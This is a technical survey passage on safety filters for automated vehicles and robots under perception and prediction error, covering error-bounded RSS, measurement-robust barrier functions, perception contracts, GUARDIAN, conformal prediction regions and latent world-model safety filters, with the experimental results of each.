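*Robustifying Controller Specifications of Cyber-Physical Systems Against Perceptual Uncertainty* (Kobayashi, Salay and colleagues, 2021) automates this change for formally modelled controllers. In its example, a heater must keep a pool between 30 and 40 °C, and its thermometer can be wrong by up to 3 °C. If the thermometer reads 29 °C, the original controller may heat the water by anything from 1 to 11 degrees. If the water is actually at 32 °C, heating it by 11 degrees would bring it to 43 °C. With the error bound, the controller has to allow for any temperature from 26 to 32 °C, so it must heat the water by 4 to 8 degrees. If the thermometer could be wrong by more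 than 5 degrees, no amount of heating would be safe for every possible temperature, and the designer would need a better sensor or a looser requirement.

*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes a version of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) that allows for perception errors. Perception supplies a set of possible worlds that contains the true one with a stated confidence, and an action must be safe in every world in the set.

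### The 38 m gap with error bounds

In the earlier RSS example, perception reported the lead car's speed as 22 m/s instead of 20 m/s, so the check approved a 38 m gap that was too short. Suppose the engineer can show that the distance is correct to within 1 m and the speed to within 2 m/s. A shorter gap or a slower lead car always makes the situation worse, so the check only has to test the worst combination, 37 m and 20 m/s. The rule requires 40.4 m at 20 m/s, so the check now rejects the gap.

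The check also refuses when the lead car really is travelling at 22 m/s and the 38 m gap is safe. It can't distinguish this case from the dangerous one, so it can't catch the dangerous one without also raising this false alarm. The table shows how much longer the reported gap has to be.

| Own speed | Reported lead speed | Gap needed if the estimate is exact | Reported gap needed with the error bounds |
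|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s | 20 m/s | 40.4 m | 46.1 m |
| 20 m/s | 22 m/s | 35.1 m | 41.4 m |
| 30 m/s | 30 m/s | 79.1 m | 87.4 m |

In dense traffic, other drivers will often move into gaps this long, and the check will intervene again. Koopman and colleagues found that variability and uncertainty in road conditions make it hard to keep RSS safe while leaving the car enough freedom to drive.

Engineers can reduce the extra margin by recording which errors occur together. Suppose that both cars appear to travel at 20 m/s and that each speed may be wrong by up to 1 m/s. If the errors are independent, the check has to allow for the car going faster than estimated while the lead car goes slower, which adds 8.3 m to the required gap. If both errors come from the car's own speed sensor, as in the earlier radar example, their effects on the gap partly cancel and add at most 3.3 m.

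### Finding a bound that holds

The calculation is easy once the engineer has an error bound, but a bound is hard to justify. Perception developers usually report average error, while a safety proof needs a bound that holds in every state the vehicle may enter. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, note that machine-learning research often focuses on average error rather than such bounds.

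Even when the error in one value has a small bound, the error in another value calculated from it may also be large. If the software calculates speed from two positions measured 0.1 seconds apart, and each position may be wrong by up to 1 m, the speed may be wrong by up to 20 m/s.

Bounds that hold with a stated probability can still fail often. At ten readings per second, a bound that is right for 99% of readings fails every ten seconds on average. As with other perception errors, the risk depends on how long each failure lasts and how often it coincides with a dangerous situation.

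### Barrier functions with an added margin

A gate only accepts or refuses an action, but a safety filter must also find a safe replacement. Many filters do this with a control barrier function, written *h*(*x*), which is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. For a robot approaching a wall, *h* could be the distance to the wall. The filter limits how fast *h* may fall as *h* approaches zero.

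The method applies to systems whose state changes at the rate *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*, where *u* is the command. The filter chooses the command closest to the planner's that satisfies

$$L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)\,u + \alpha(h(x)) \ge 0$$

Here $L_f h(x)$ is the rate at which *h* would change without any command, and $L_g h(x)\,u$ is what the command adds to that rate. The function α increases with *h* and is zero when *h* is zero, so *h* may fall quickly far from the boundary but can't fall at all on it. If the command sets the robot's speed and α(*h*) = *h*, the robot may approach the wall at no more than 2 m/s from 2 m away and 0.5 m/s from 0.5 m away, so it never reaches the wall.

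That argument assumes that the filter has the true state. Dean and colleagues replace the condition with a stricter one that uses the estimate:

$$L_f h(\hat{x}) + L_g h(\hat{x})\,u + \alpha(h(\hat{x})) - \epsilon\,(K_f + K_\alpha + K_g\lVert u\rVert) \ge 0$$

The error bound is ε. Each constant *K* is the most that one of the three terms can change when the state changes by one unit, so the subtracted amount covers the largest difference that the error could make. This amount grows with the size of the command, because the filter may be wrong about the direction in which a strong command pushes *h*. For the robot near the wall, only $K_\alpha$ matters, and it equals 1. If the robot's distance sensor can be wrong by up to 0.3 m and reads 0.5 m, the robot may approach at no more than 0.2 m/s. At a reading of 0.2 m, it must back away.

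Dean and colleagues tested the method on a simulated Segway that had to keep its tilt within limits. When the measured tilt was wrong by a constant 0.2, the ordinary filter let the Segway leave the safe set, but the stricter filter kept it inside. The same happened when a model trained on 800 camera images estimated the tilt and position. The theorem did not strictly cover the stricter filter's run in the camera test, because the largest error was 0.201 and the filter assumed at most 0.2. Dean and colleagues also estimated the constants *K* from points on a grid, which could miss a steeper change between the points.

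The paper also derives how much error the method can tolerate in each state, so developers can see where perception has to be most accurate. In its simplified model, one part of the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of nearby training examples, so halving that part takes four times as many. It therefore makes sense to collect most data in the states that tolerate the least error.

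When the error is too large, no command may satisfy the stricter condition. Designers often let the software relax the condition slightly so that it always returns a command, but the relaxed condition no longer guarantees safety. *A Recursive CBF Framework for Safety under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2026) instead proposes a filter that keeps the system inside a smaller part of the safe set, where there is always a command that is safe despite the uncertainty. A driving check can have the same problem, because refusing a plan helps only if the car can still do something safe instead.

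### Perception contracts

A single error bound for all situations is usually too strict in some and too loose in others. A perception contract sets a separate limit for each true state. It is a function *M* that takes a state *x* and gives a set of outputs that perception may produce there. It has to meet two conditions for every state in the safe region *R*:

- Conformance means that the real output always lies in *M*(*x*), in every environment that the contract covers.
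- Correctness means that the system stays in *R* whichever output in *M*(*x*) the controller receives.

Hsieh, Li and colleagues, in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* (2022), built such a function for a simulated car that kept its lane with LaneNet, a widely used lane-detection network. They divided the car's possible positions and headings into as many as 160 cells. In each cell, they fitted a linear function to LaneNet's recorded outputs to capture its typical bias, and used that as the centre of the set. They then chose a radius just short of the nearest output that would make the controller violate the safety requirement.

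The safety requirement therefore determines the size of the set, and correctness holds by construction. The construction doesn't guarantee conformance, so Hsieh and colleagues measured the share of LaneNet's outputs that fell inside the set. With 300 images per cell, the true share is at most 6.2 percentage points below the measured one, at 90% confidence. In some cells the measured share was over 90%. They warn against treating this share as the probability that the car is safe, because it depends on how they chose the images. They sampled evenly from simulated positions, three types of road and two lighting conditions, and real driving has a different mix.

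The share was lowest near the centre of the lane, where the car is safest. The requirement was that the car's deviation from the centre must never grow, and a car that is already centred can't meet it unless perception is almost perfect. A poor score can therefore result from the choice of requirement as well as from the network.

A check can't use *M* while the vehicle is driving, because *M* takes the true state as input and the check doesn't know it. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* therefore inverts *M*. For each output *y*, the preimage $M^{-1}(y)$ is the set of states in which perception might produce *y*.

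The attack on OpenPilot gives an example of such a set. It added 38 m to real gaps below 20 m and 10 m to those between 25 and 80 m, so if a car may be under this attack, a reading of 50 m could mean a real gap of 50, 40 or 12 m. An RSS check that requires a gap of at least 40.4 m must reject that reading, and it can't approve any reading below 58 m. That margin may be tolerable, but it covers only errors of the sizes in that experiment.

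The paper's system picks the riskiest state in the set and gives it to the controller as if it were the measurement. The proof requires that a command that is safe in the riskiest state is also safe in all the others. This works for braking, since braking hard enough for a gap of 12 m is also enough for 40 m. For steering, the paper gives an example that ranks states by distance from the lane centre, but this ranking fails if the set includes states near both edges. A car near the left edge has to steer right, and the same command could take a car near the right edge out of its lane.

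The experiments used a simulated car that followed another vehicle and kept its lane, with three roads, six weather conditions and three steering controllers. To learn the preimage, the researchers recorded 5,000 pairs of true states and perception outputs. They trained a network whose weights vary randomly each time it runs, so repeated runs give a range of possible states.

All 54 scenarios were safe with perfect perception, but only the nine in clear weather were safe with real perception. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe, and those runs took 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception. The paper doesn't compare the method with a fixed safety margin, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from the learned set.

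The learned set contained the true state for 91.2% of test data, and the paper attributes all 12 remaining failures to cases where it did not. But the controller also seems to matter. On the same roads and in the same bad weather, the correction recovered all 15 scenarios with one controller, 12 with another and 6 with the third. Some controllers may be able to correct a brief error, while others may take the car into states where the learned set fits badly.

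### Bounding a network's output under attack

Recorded data can't show how far an attacker could push a network's output. *GUARDIAN* calculates this limit for each image while the system runs, and then chooses a command in four steps:

1. The engineer assumes that an attacker can change each sensor value by at most ε.
2. Verification software calculates guaranteed upper and lower limits on the network's output for every possible original input within ε of the one received.
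3. The filter widens these limits by the network's ordinary error, which the developers measure after training. The result is a set $\bar{X}$ that should contain the true state.
4. The filter accepts the planner's command if it is safe for every state in the set, and otherwise looks for a better one.

The last step uses reachability analysis, which calculates in advance a value *V*(*x*) for each state. The value is zero or positive if some sequence of commands can keep the system safe from then on, even against the worst disturbances, and negative if not. For a command *u*, the filter calculates the worst value that could follow:

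$$\Phi(\bar{X}, u) = \min_{s \in \bar{X},\; d \in D} V(f(s, u, d))$$

Here *d* is a disturbance from the allowed set *D*, and *f* gives the next state. If Φ is at least zero, the filter lets the planner's command through. Otherwise, it uses the command that makes Φ as large as possible.

The proof depends on two assumptions. The first is that, near the boundary of the safe region, states close together share a direction of control that makes all of them safer, or at least no less safe. Engineers can check this before deployment. The second is that the attack and the ordinary error are small enough that, whenever the filter intervenes, each state in the set is either too far inside the safe region for any command to take it out in one step, or near the boundary, where the shared direction exists. The software has to check this while running because the size of the set depends on the image.

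In the main experiment, a simulated aircraft taxied at 5 m/s along a runway and had to stay within 10 m of the centreline. A network estimated its position and heading from camera images. With ε = 0.021, the attack took the aircraft off the runway unless the filter was running. At one point the set of possible positions extended past the runway's edge, so the filter couldn't find a command with Φ above zero. It then steered the aircraft as hard as possible to the right, which was the safe direction for every state in the set.

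The paper also sampled 100,000 runs with different starting states and disturbances, and none left the runway. These runs all followed the same attacked trajectory and its commands, and the simulation moved any state that left the calculated set back into it. They therefore support the reasoning about what is safe within the set, but they cover only one attack and don't test whether the set is correct.

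Each step took 0.032 seconds, well within the 0.1 seconds available. But the images were only 8 by 16 pixels, or 128 values if they were greyscale, while LaneNet's input has about 393,000 values. Hsieh and colleagues noted in 2022 that working perception networks were much larger than those in verification competitions.

The verification also covers only small changes to the image. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the limit of 0.021 is about five of 256 brightness levels, so a sticker that turns a few pixels from black to white exceeds it. The runtime check can't detect this, because it tests whether the set is small enough for the assumed ε and can't measure what the attacker did. The verification also doesn't show that the network is right about an unaltered image. That still depends on the measured ordinary error, which may understate the error on roads or in weather missing from the data.

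*GUARDIAN* compares its filter with three barrier methods on a system that moves along a line. The system's sensor is much more sensitive to noise near the lower boundary than near the upper one. One of the three methods, from *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2025), doesn't require the size of the error to be known in advance.

| Method | Noise up to 0.1 | Noise up to 0.2 |
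|---|---|---|
| Measurement-robust barrier function (Dean and colleagues) | Safe but more cautious than GUARDIAN | The optimization fails to find a command |
| Robust barrier function (2025) | Equally cautious at both boundaries | Guarantees only a larger region than the original safe set |
| Version that adapts to the error | Less cautious, but crosses the lower boundary | Guarantees only a larger region than the original safe set |
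| GUARDIAN | Intervenes only at the lower boundary | Stays safe and becomes more cautious |

GUARDIAN does best here because it accounts for the sensor's varying sensitivity, and the paper proves that the first assumption holds for this system. A vehicle that has to steer around obstacles is a harder case.

### When no single direction is safe

Suppose an obstacle is straight ahead and the estimate can't show whether the robot is slightly left or right of it. The robot should steer toward whichever side it is on. Neither direction is better for every state in the set, so GUARDIAN's first assumption fails.

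In *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, Rober, Jia and How (2026) found that GUARDIAN, which two of them also developed, then caused collisions and often failed to get past the obstacle in time. The Duality CBF, another filter that looks for a command that is safe for the whole set, had similar problems to a lesser extent. Barrier methods that steer according to the estimate and add a margin avoid this delay, but they collide more often as the error grows.

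Rober and colleagues propose a compromise called the DMR-CBF:

$$\min_{s \in \bar{X}}\left[L_f h(s) + \alpha(h(s))\right] + L_g h(\hat{x})\,u \ge 0$$

The filter by Rober and colleagues assumes the worst case for how the robot's safety will change without a command, but relies on the estimate for the effect of steering. This lets the robot commit to one side. It also weakens the safety guarantee, though after choosing a command the filter can calculate whether an error in the estimated steering effect could have made that command unsafe. If not, the command is proven safe. Rober and colleagues don't report how often their commands passed this test.

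They also trained a network, the NMR-CBF, to imitate this filter and then tuned it in simulation to intervene less. The NMR-CBF has no proof. The table shows results for a simulated quadrotor drone that had to fly around an obstacle, with 1,000 runs per method and their error setting at 0.3.

| Filter | Collisions or other violations | Ran out of time | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
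| Ordinary barrier function | 17.7% | 0% | 0.47 ms |
| Robust barrier function, small margin | 15.5% | 0% | 0.51 ms |
| Robust barrier function, large margin | 3.8% | 0% | 0.59 ms |
| Version that adapts to the error | 15.7% | 0% | 0.54 ms |
| Duality CBF | 0% | 2.0% | 45.28 ms |
| DMR-CBF | 0% | 0% | 2.27 ms |
| NMR-CBF | 0% | 0% | 0.57 ms |

The Duality CBF's main disadvantage in this test is computing time. Rober and colleagues call it overly conservative, but that fits their simpler two-dimensional test better. Here, the drone reached its goal in an average of 4.68 seconds with the Duality CBF and 4.56 seconds with the network version. Zero violations in 1,000 runs is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true violation rate of up to 0.3%.

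GUARDIAN was left out of the drone test because it usually has to divide the state space into a grid, and a drone's state has 12 variables. At 50 points per variable, the grid would have 125,000 points for the taxiing aircraft, which has three variables, and about 2 × 10²⁰ for the drone. Learned approximations of *V* could avoid the grid, but the engineer would then have to bound their errors too.

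Rober and colleagues also ran tests on a Unitree Go2 robot dog that estimated its position from its own movement. The robot underestimated the distance it had travelled by up to 18%, and they added a sideways error of 15 cm. The ordinary filter avoided both obstacles in seven of ten runs, and the network version did so in all ten. The test had few runs, and Rober and colleagues had set the error bound to cover both errors. It therefore shows that the filter can use a correct bound on a real robot, but it did not test how to find that bound.

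### Rewriting yes-or-no conditions

These methods suit measurements such as distance and speed. Many checks also depend on yes-or-no detections, such as whether an obstacle is in the lane. Fränzle and Hein, in *Safer Than Perception* (2024), rewrite such checks to tolerate known error rates.

In their example, the software divides the road ahead into 15 cells, and a detector reports for each cell whether it contains part of a flat obstacle. The detector recognizes an occupied cell 85% of the time and wrongly reports an empty one as occupied 20% of the time. Every obstacle that matters covers at least six cells. With perfect detection, the conditions "at least one cell is occupied" and "at least six cells are occupied" would therefore always give the same answer, but with the real detector they often give different answers.

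| Occupied cells required | False report when the road is empty | Correct report of a six-cell obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.5% | 99.9998% |
| 2 | 83.3% | 99.94% |
| 3 | 60.2% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 35.2% | 99.2% |
| 5 | 16.4% | 95.4% |
| 6 | 6.1% | 83.4% |

The right threshold depends on what the condition permits. Fränzle and Hein consider a car that may swerve into the oncoming lane if there is an obstacle in its own. A false report of an obstacle could cause a dangerous swerve, so they prefer a high threshold for this condition. But the car also has to confirm that the oncoming lane is empty before it swerves. Missing an obstacle is the dangerous error in that check, and a threshold of six would miss about one obstacle in six. A threshold of one would almost never miss an obstacle, but it would report a false one 96.5% of the time, so the check would nearly always forbid the manoeuvre.

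For more complicated conditions, Fränzle and Hein let an optimizer choose the wording. Some combinations of detections can't be literally true, such as an obstacle that covers only two cells, so the designer is free to decide how the condition treats them. The optimizer chooses the treatment that makes correct approvals as frequent as possible while keeping false ones below a set limit. A direct calculation becomes impractical beyond about 20 detections, so they suggest grouping similar cases to reduce the work. They had not yet tested the method in experiments.

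The percentages also assume that the detector's errors in different cells are independent. Fränzle and Hein acknowledge that errors in neighbouring cells will be related but expect similar effects. This expectation seems too optimistic for the smallest percentages. With a threshold of one, the calculated chance of missing an obstacle is about 2 in a million. If fog or an unusual shape hides just 1% of obstacles from the detector completely, the chance rises to about 1 in 100, and no threshold can reduce it.

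### Objects that are not on the list

Fränzle and Hein distinguish errors about an object's position or speed from errors about its type and errors about whether it exists. They describe the last two as relatively frequent and cite detection rates that often fall below two thirds in poor visibility.

A bound on position error, however large, doesn't cover a missed object, because the check has no reported position to apply it to. If the engineer added states with an undetected car ahead to the set of possible states, the check would reject every plan to drive on, because the car could be just in front of the bumper. To approve any movement, the check needs evidence that the space ahead is empty, which a list of detected objects doesn't provide.

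## Checking plans against predicted futures

A plan covers the next few seconds, but even a complete and accurate list of objects describes only the present. Many checks therefore compare the plan with predicted positions. A second radar can reveal a wrong distance immediately, but no sensor can confirm where a pedestrian will be in two seconds until those two seconds have passed.

The vehicle's own action can also change the outcome. When a car merges, the driver behind may slow down or close the gap, depending partly on how assertively the car moves over. A forecast learned from recordings of one planner may therefore be wrong for another. Similarly, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that a simulator that reproduces the accident rate of one driving policy may still lack a human reaction that only a new policy provokes. In their view, engineers can use recorded data to validate sensing,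 but not driving decisions.

An engineer can design the check to ignore forecasts and assume limits on what others may do, to surround each forecast with a region based on past errors, or to use a learned world model that predicts failure directly.

### Limits on what others may do

The RSS rule allows for any braking by the lead car up to a chosen limit instead of forecasting how it will brake, so an error in the prediction software can't affect this part of the check. The planner can still use forecasts to choose a comfortable path.

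The limits can't cover everything that is physically possible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a car in the middle lane of a busy highway can't stop its neighbours from hitting it, and could avoid such situations only by staying parked. They draw on the legal duty of care, which lets drivers make reasonable assumptions about how badly others will behave.

Standard 2846 from the engineering standards body IEEE (2022, amended in 2025) lists assumptions that developers must consider. For each of several traffic situations, it names the quantities that need a limit. When a vehicle follows another, the limit applies to the lead vehicle's braking. For a pedestrian crossing the road, the list includes speed, change of direction and response time. The limits should cover "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which IEEE defines as technically possible and "with a credible or measurable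 rate of occurrence". The working group's overview writes the limits as symbols, and a companion document gives guidance on choosing the numbers.

The choice makes a large difference. The table uses the earlier RSS example, with both cars at 20 m/s, and changes only the lead car's assumed hardest braking. The last column shows how many cars per hour could use the lane if every car were 5 m long and kept exactly the required gap.

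| Assumed hardest braking | Origin of the value | Required gap | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 m/s² | Driver model in UN Regulation 157 | 36.8 m | 1,720 |
| 8 m/s² | Earlier example | 40.4 m | 1,590 |
| 10 m/s² | German rule for automated vehicles | 45.4 m | 1,430 |
| 39 m/s² (4 g) | A race car | 60.3 m | 1,100 |
| Unlimited | Lead car stops instantly | 65.4 m | 1,020 |

The UN value comes from *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), and the German value from IEEE's overview. *Analysis of draft EU ADS Performance Requirements* (2021) uses the race car to show that a theoretical worst case leads to overly cautious driving. It also warns that manufacturers will make different assumptions if regulators leave the limits undefined.

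The safety of the check now depends on the choice of limit. With the UN value, the check would approve the 38 m gap that was too short in the earlier example. But the Volvo in the Uber crash could brake at about 9 m/s². If a lead car braked that hard with the follower 36.8 m behind, and the follower braked only as hard as the rule requires, they would collide at about 26 km/h.

Data can inform that choice but not settle it. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) fits a statistical distribution to recorded braking. If "foreseeable" means happening at least once in ten hours of driving, braking harder than 2.34 m/s² is not foreseeable. Yet a fleet of 1,000 cars could encounter such braking up to 100 times an hour. The paper uses this threshold to decide which collisions count as foreseeable, but it would be far too low as a limit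 on the braking assumed when setting following distances.

Limits for pedestrians vary even more. IEEE's overview cites an average walking speed of 1.5 m/s at one type of crosswalk, a maximum of 4.6 m/s for people crossing elsewhere, and a running speed of 12.4 m/s. In two seconds, pedestrians moving at these speeds would cover about 3, 9 and 25 m. A car that allowed for pedestrians running at 12.4 m/s could hardly move along a busy street.

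The check also depends on perception. Because the standard sets separate limits for pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles, misclassifying an object can cause the check to apply the wrong limit. IEEE places perception and prediction errors outside the standard's scope and says that following the standard does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

Koopman and colleagues argue that few people would want to use a car that kept the same worst-case distance on a dry, flat road as on an icy hill. They propose dividing driving conditions into small regions, each with its own limits and proof. This allows the car to drive less cautiously in some conditions, but the check then relies on an estimate of which region the car is in, and that estimate can be wrong too.

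### What caution costs in traffic

Drivers who cut in can reduce a lane's capacity further. *The Impact of Cut-ins on Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Flow* (2026) models human drivers who move in front of a cooperative automated car when the gap is 12 m, but want 23 m in front of another human driver. When half the cars are automated, the lane's capacity falls from about 1,400 to 1,300 vehicles an hour. It rises above the original level only when more than 85% are automated.

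*Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic* (2026) finds that current automated cars keep shorter gaps than human drivers at medium and high speeds, which increases capacity. At low speeds they keep longer gaps, so they don't help in congestion, where capacity matters most. How much cautious driving reduces capacity therefore depends on where the car drives.

*Vision Zero* (2019) argues that a version of RSS for driver assistance could eliminate accidents without reducing traffic flow. Its guarantee depends on every driver complying, which won't happen while some people on the road drive without such assistance.

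Worst-case limits suit situations where physics restricts what others can do and the vehicle has room for the margin, such as following a truck on a highway. In a crowd, these limits may rule out every movement, so the robot must rely partly on forecasts.

### A region based on past errors

Conformal prediction turns a forecast into a region that should contain the true outcome with a chosen probability. It works with any prediction software and needs no formula for how people move. The engineer sets a failure probability δ and collects *k* recorded cases that developers did not use to train the predictor. For each case, the engineer measures the distance between the predicted and the actual position. The radius *C* of the region is the *p*-th smallest of these errors, where

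$$p = \lceil (k+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 errors and δ = 0.05, *p* is 100 × 0.95 = 95. If the 95th smallest error is 1.2 m, the check draws a circle with a radius of 1.2 m around each predicted position and rejects plans that come too close to the circle.

If the new case resembles the recorded ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 95% chance of falling in the first 95 places, where errors are no larger than 1.2 m.

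The same 99 errors are too few for a probability of 99.9%. The formula then gives *p* = 100, which is more than 99, so the region becomes infinitely large. The engineer needs at least 999 errors.

The 95% is also an average over all cases. Suppose nine in ten pedestrians walk steadily and always stay inside the circle, while one in ten turns suddenly and stays inside only half the time. Overall coverage is 95%, but it is 50% for the people hardest to predict. An engineer can calibrate separately for such groups if the software can recognize them in advance.

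### A planning experiment at a crowded intersection

*Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) builds these regions into a planner. At every step, the planner predicts where each pedestrian will go, adds the region's radius for each future moment to the required safety distance, and looks for a path that keeps at least that far from the predicted positions. It carries out only the first command, then repeats the process with new observations.

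Replanning matters because the regions grow as the forecast reaches further ahead. In a simulation with a robot and three pedestrians, a planner that fixed its whole route at the start had an average cost of 414, compared with 367 for one that replanned. In a larger test at an intersection, the planner could not fix its whole route at the start because no path satisfied the constraints from all the regions.

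The intersection test used the driving simulator CARLA, with four pedestrians and a planning step every half second. Lindemann and colleagues wanted at most a 5% chance that a region would fail at any step. The simplest way to ensure this is to divide the 5% by the number of steps. Over 30 steps, each region may fail at most 0.17% of the time, so with 1,500 calibration runs, the second-largest error sets the radius.

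The car violated the safety distance in one of 100 runs, fewer than the five permitted. At 95% confidence, the true rate could be as high as 4.7%.

However, the guarantee does not strictly cover this test. Each run lasted 60 steps, but Lindemann and colleagues had only enough calibration data to calculate the regions for 30. They also used the smallest radius found for each forecast length, and let the planner relax the safety constraint when their simple vehicle model didn't match the simulator. The pedestrians followed paths from the test recordings, so they couldn't react to the car.

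Even a 5% bound on failure over a run of 15 or 30 seconds is far too weak for a car's final safety check. An hour contains 7,200 half-second steps, and keeping every forecast in that hour inside its region with a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ would take about 70 billion calibration runs by this method. The actual requirement may be lower, because a pedestrian who leaves the region won't always be hit, but the gap is still very large. Conformal regions suit a slow delivery robot, where an occasional close pass is acceptable, or a planner with a stricter check behind it.

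### When past errors stop being a guide

The ranking argument depends on exchangeability. Cases are exchangeable if shuffling their order would not change their joint probability, so the new case is statistically no different from the recorded ones. Successive frames from one drive don't meet this condition, because each resembles the last. Lindemann and colleagues therefore treat each complete recording as one case.

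Three common changes break exchangeability:

- **A new planner.** Lindemann and colleagues assume that the robot's actions don't change how pedestrians move, which they consider approximately true of a cautious car. A planner that passes closer may make people jump back or stop, producing movements missing from the recordings.
- **A new city.** If people there cross more abruptly, 20% of the errors might exceed 1.2 m. A circle labelled 95% would then contain the true position only 80% of the time, and the calculation would give no warning.
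- **An attacker.** Ordinary recordings don't contain the errors that an attacker would choose to cause.

The first two changes can be gradual, and Lindemann and colleagues point to a robust version of the method that gives some protection against them. It covers every distribution within a stated distance of the recorded one. The engineer has to justify that distance, much as they would justify a worst-case limit.

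Adaptive conformal prediction instead adjusts the region during operation, enlarging it after a miss and shrinking it after a series of successes. *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses such regions to build a shield that blocks risky actions near moving agents. *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends conformal regions to two further planning frameworks. Adaptation can restore average coverage over a long period, but the region grows only after a forecast has missed, which may be too late if the first miss is a child running into the road.

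### Learning which actions lead to failure

Both worst-case limits and conformal regions need a description of danger, such as a minimum distance. Some failures are easy to see but hard to describe this way. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, give the example of a robot that spills candy when it lifts an open bag. To describe that spill, an engineer would have to model the bag, the gripper and every piece of candy.

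The latent safety filter learns from images instead. A world model's encoder compresses the camera images into a list of numbers *z*, called the latent state. The model predicts the next latent state for any proposed action. A second network, trained on images people labelled safe or failed, gives each latent state a score ℓ(*z*), which is negative if a failure is visible.

The score alone reacts too late, because the candy is already on the table when the failure becomes visible. The filter therefore uses a value *V* that looks ahead, like the one in GUARDIAN:

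$$V(z) = \min\left\{\ell(z),\; \max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}\left[V(z')\right]\right\}$$

Here *z*′ is the predicted next state after action *a*, and 𝔼 is the average over the model's predictions. Suppose a robot has just jerked the bag upward. No candy has fallen, so ℓ is +0.5, but the best available action leads to a state with a value of −0.3. The smaller number is −0.3, so the robot can no longer prevent a spill.

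Nakamura and colleagues train a network to approximate *V* by trial and error inside the world model, so learning doesn't require more real candy spills. In operation, the filter allows a proposed command if the value of the predicted state is above a small threshold. Otherwise, it substitutes the action it has learned is safest.

The formula's use of an average is a weakness in a safety check. If an action has a 90% chance of a value of +0.4 and a 10% chance of −1, its average is +0.26, so the filter could approve it. Nakamura and colleagues mention that designers could use the worst of several predictions instead.

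### Falling blocks and spilled candy

In one simulation, a robot arm had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. In one failed attempt, *V* became negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, while the score ℓ became negative at step 28, when they had fallen. Over 50 runs, the filter reduced the share with a fallen block from 36% to 20%, and the robot finished the task in every run in which no block fell.

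In this test, the robot's task policy and the filter used the same world model, so an error in the model could cause errors in both. The experiment doesn't show how many of the remaining failures happened this way.

The candy test used a real robot arm and 1,300 training recordings, including 150 in which the robot spilled candy. Nakamura and colleagues also trained a deliberately unsafe policy on demonstrations that lifted the bag by its closed end, with the opening sealed so that nothing could fall out. With the bag open and no filter, this policy spilled candy in 11 of 15 runs. With the filter, it spilled candy in four, and three of those spills involved a single piece. A good policy spilled one piece in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter didn't seem to interfere with it.

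Nakamura and colleagues then replayed an unsafe movement with unfamiliar bags. The filter still prevented spills when they changed the colour of the bag or covered the table with a black cloth. It failed with bags of classic and peanut M&M's, which are stiffer and hold candy of a different weight. With the classic bag, the filter intervened too late. The researchers suspect that the encoder represented the new bags as similar to the familiar ones, and that the model wrongly predicted they would move the same way.

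### Unfamiliar dangers that look safe

A world model can make a worse mistake when its training data lack a particular danger. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows this with a simulated car that must avoid two areas. The training data never showed the car entering one of them. When the model predicted a path into that area, it produced a scene like those in its training data, in which the car had suddenly jumped to a safe place. The filter therefore counted the path as safe. Liu and colleagues call such a false certificate a "predictive safety illusion".

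Gaps in the training data can cause false alarms instead of false-safe verdicts. In a driving test by Nakamura and colleagues, a model trained without any right turns classified states as unsafe if the car could escape only by turning right.

Seo and colleagues add a measure of unfamiliarity. They train several networks to predict the next latent state from the current state and action. If the networks disagree, the situation is probably unlike the training data. The measure subtracts the randomness that each network predicts on its own, because a familiar event, such as the roll of a die, can also be unpredictable.

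The filter then treats high disagreement as a failure. If *u* is the disagreement and ε its threshold, the new score is

$$\tilde{\ell} = \min\left\{\ell(z),\; \kappa(\epsilon-u)\right\}$$

where κ is a positive scaling factor. The score becomes negative when a failure is visible or *u* exceeds ε. Seo and colleagues recalculate *V* with this score, so the robot also avoids actions that would later force it into unfamiliar situations.

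The measure has to examine the state and action together, because a predicted state can look familiar when the model has replaced an unknown outcome with a known one. In a driving simulation where the training data contained no failures, a detector that examined only the predicted state led to a filter that recognized 56% of unsafe states. Seo and colleagues' measure raised this to 95%.

The filter's threshold is set by conformal prediction, which guarantees a limit on how often the filter raises a false alarm by mistaking a familiar action for an unfamiliar one. The guarantee doesn't limit how many unfamiliar dangers the filter misses, because the calibration data contain none. In the driving simulation, raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states recognized from 95% to 43%, so a poorly chosen threshold could remove most of the protection.

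### What the threshold gained and cost

Seo and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated robot that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. They ran each version from 1,000 random starting positions.

| Filter | Succeeded safely | Failed | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent safety filter without the threshold | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
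| With a threshold on disagreement and randomness together | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
| With a threshold on disagreement alone | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

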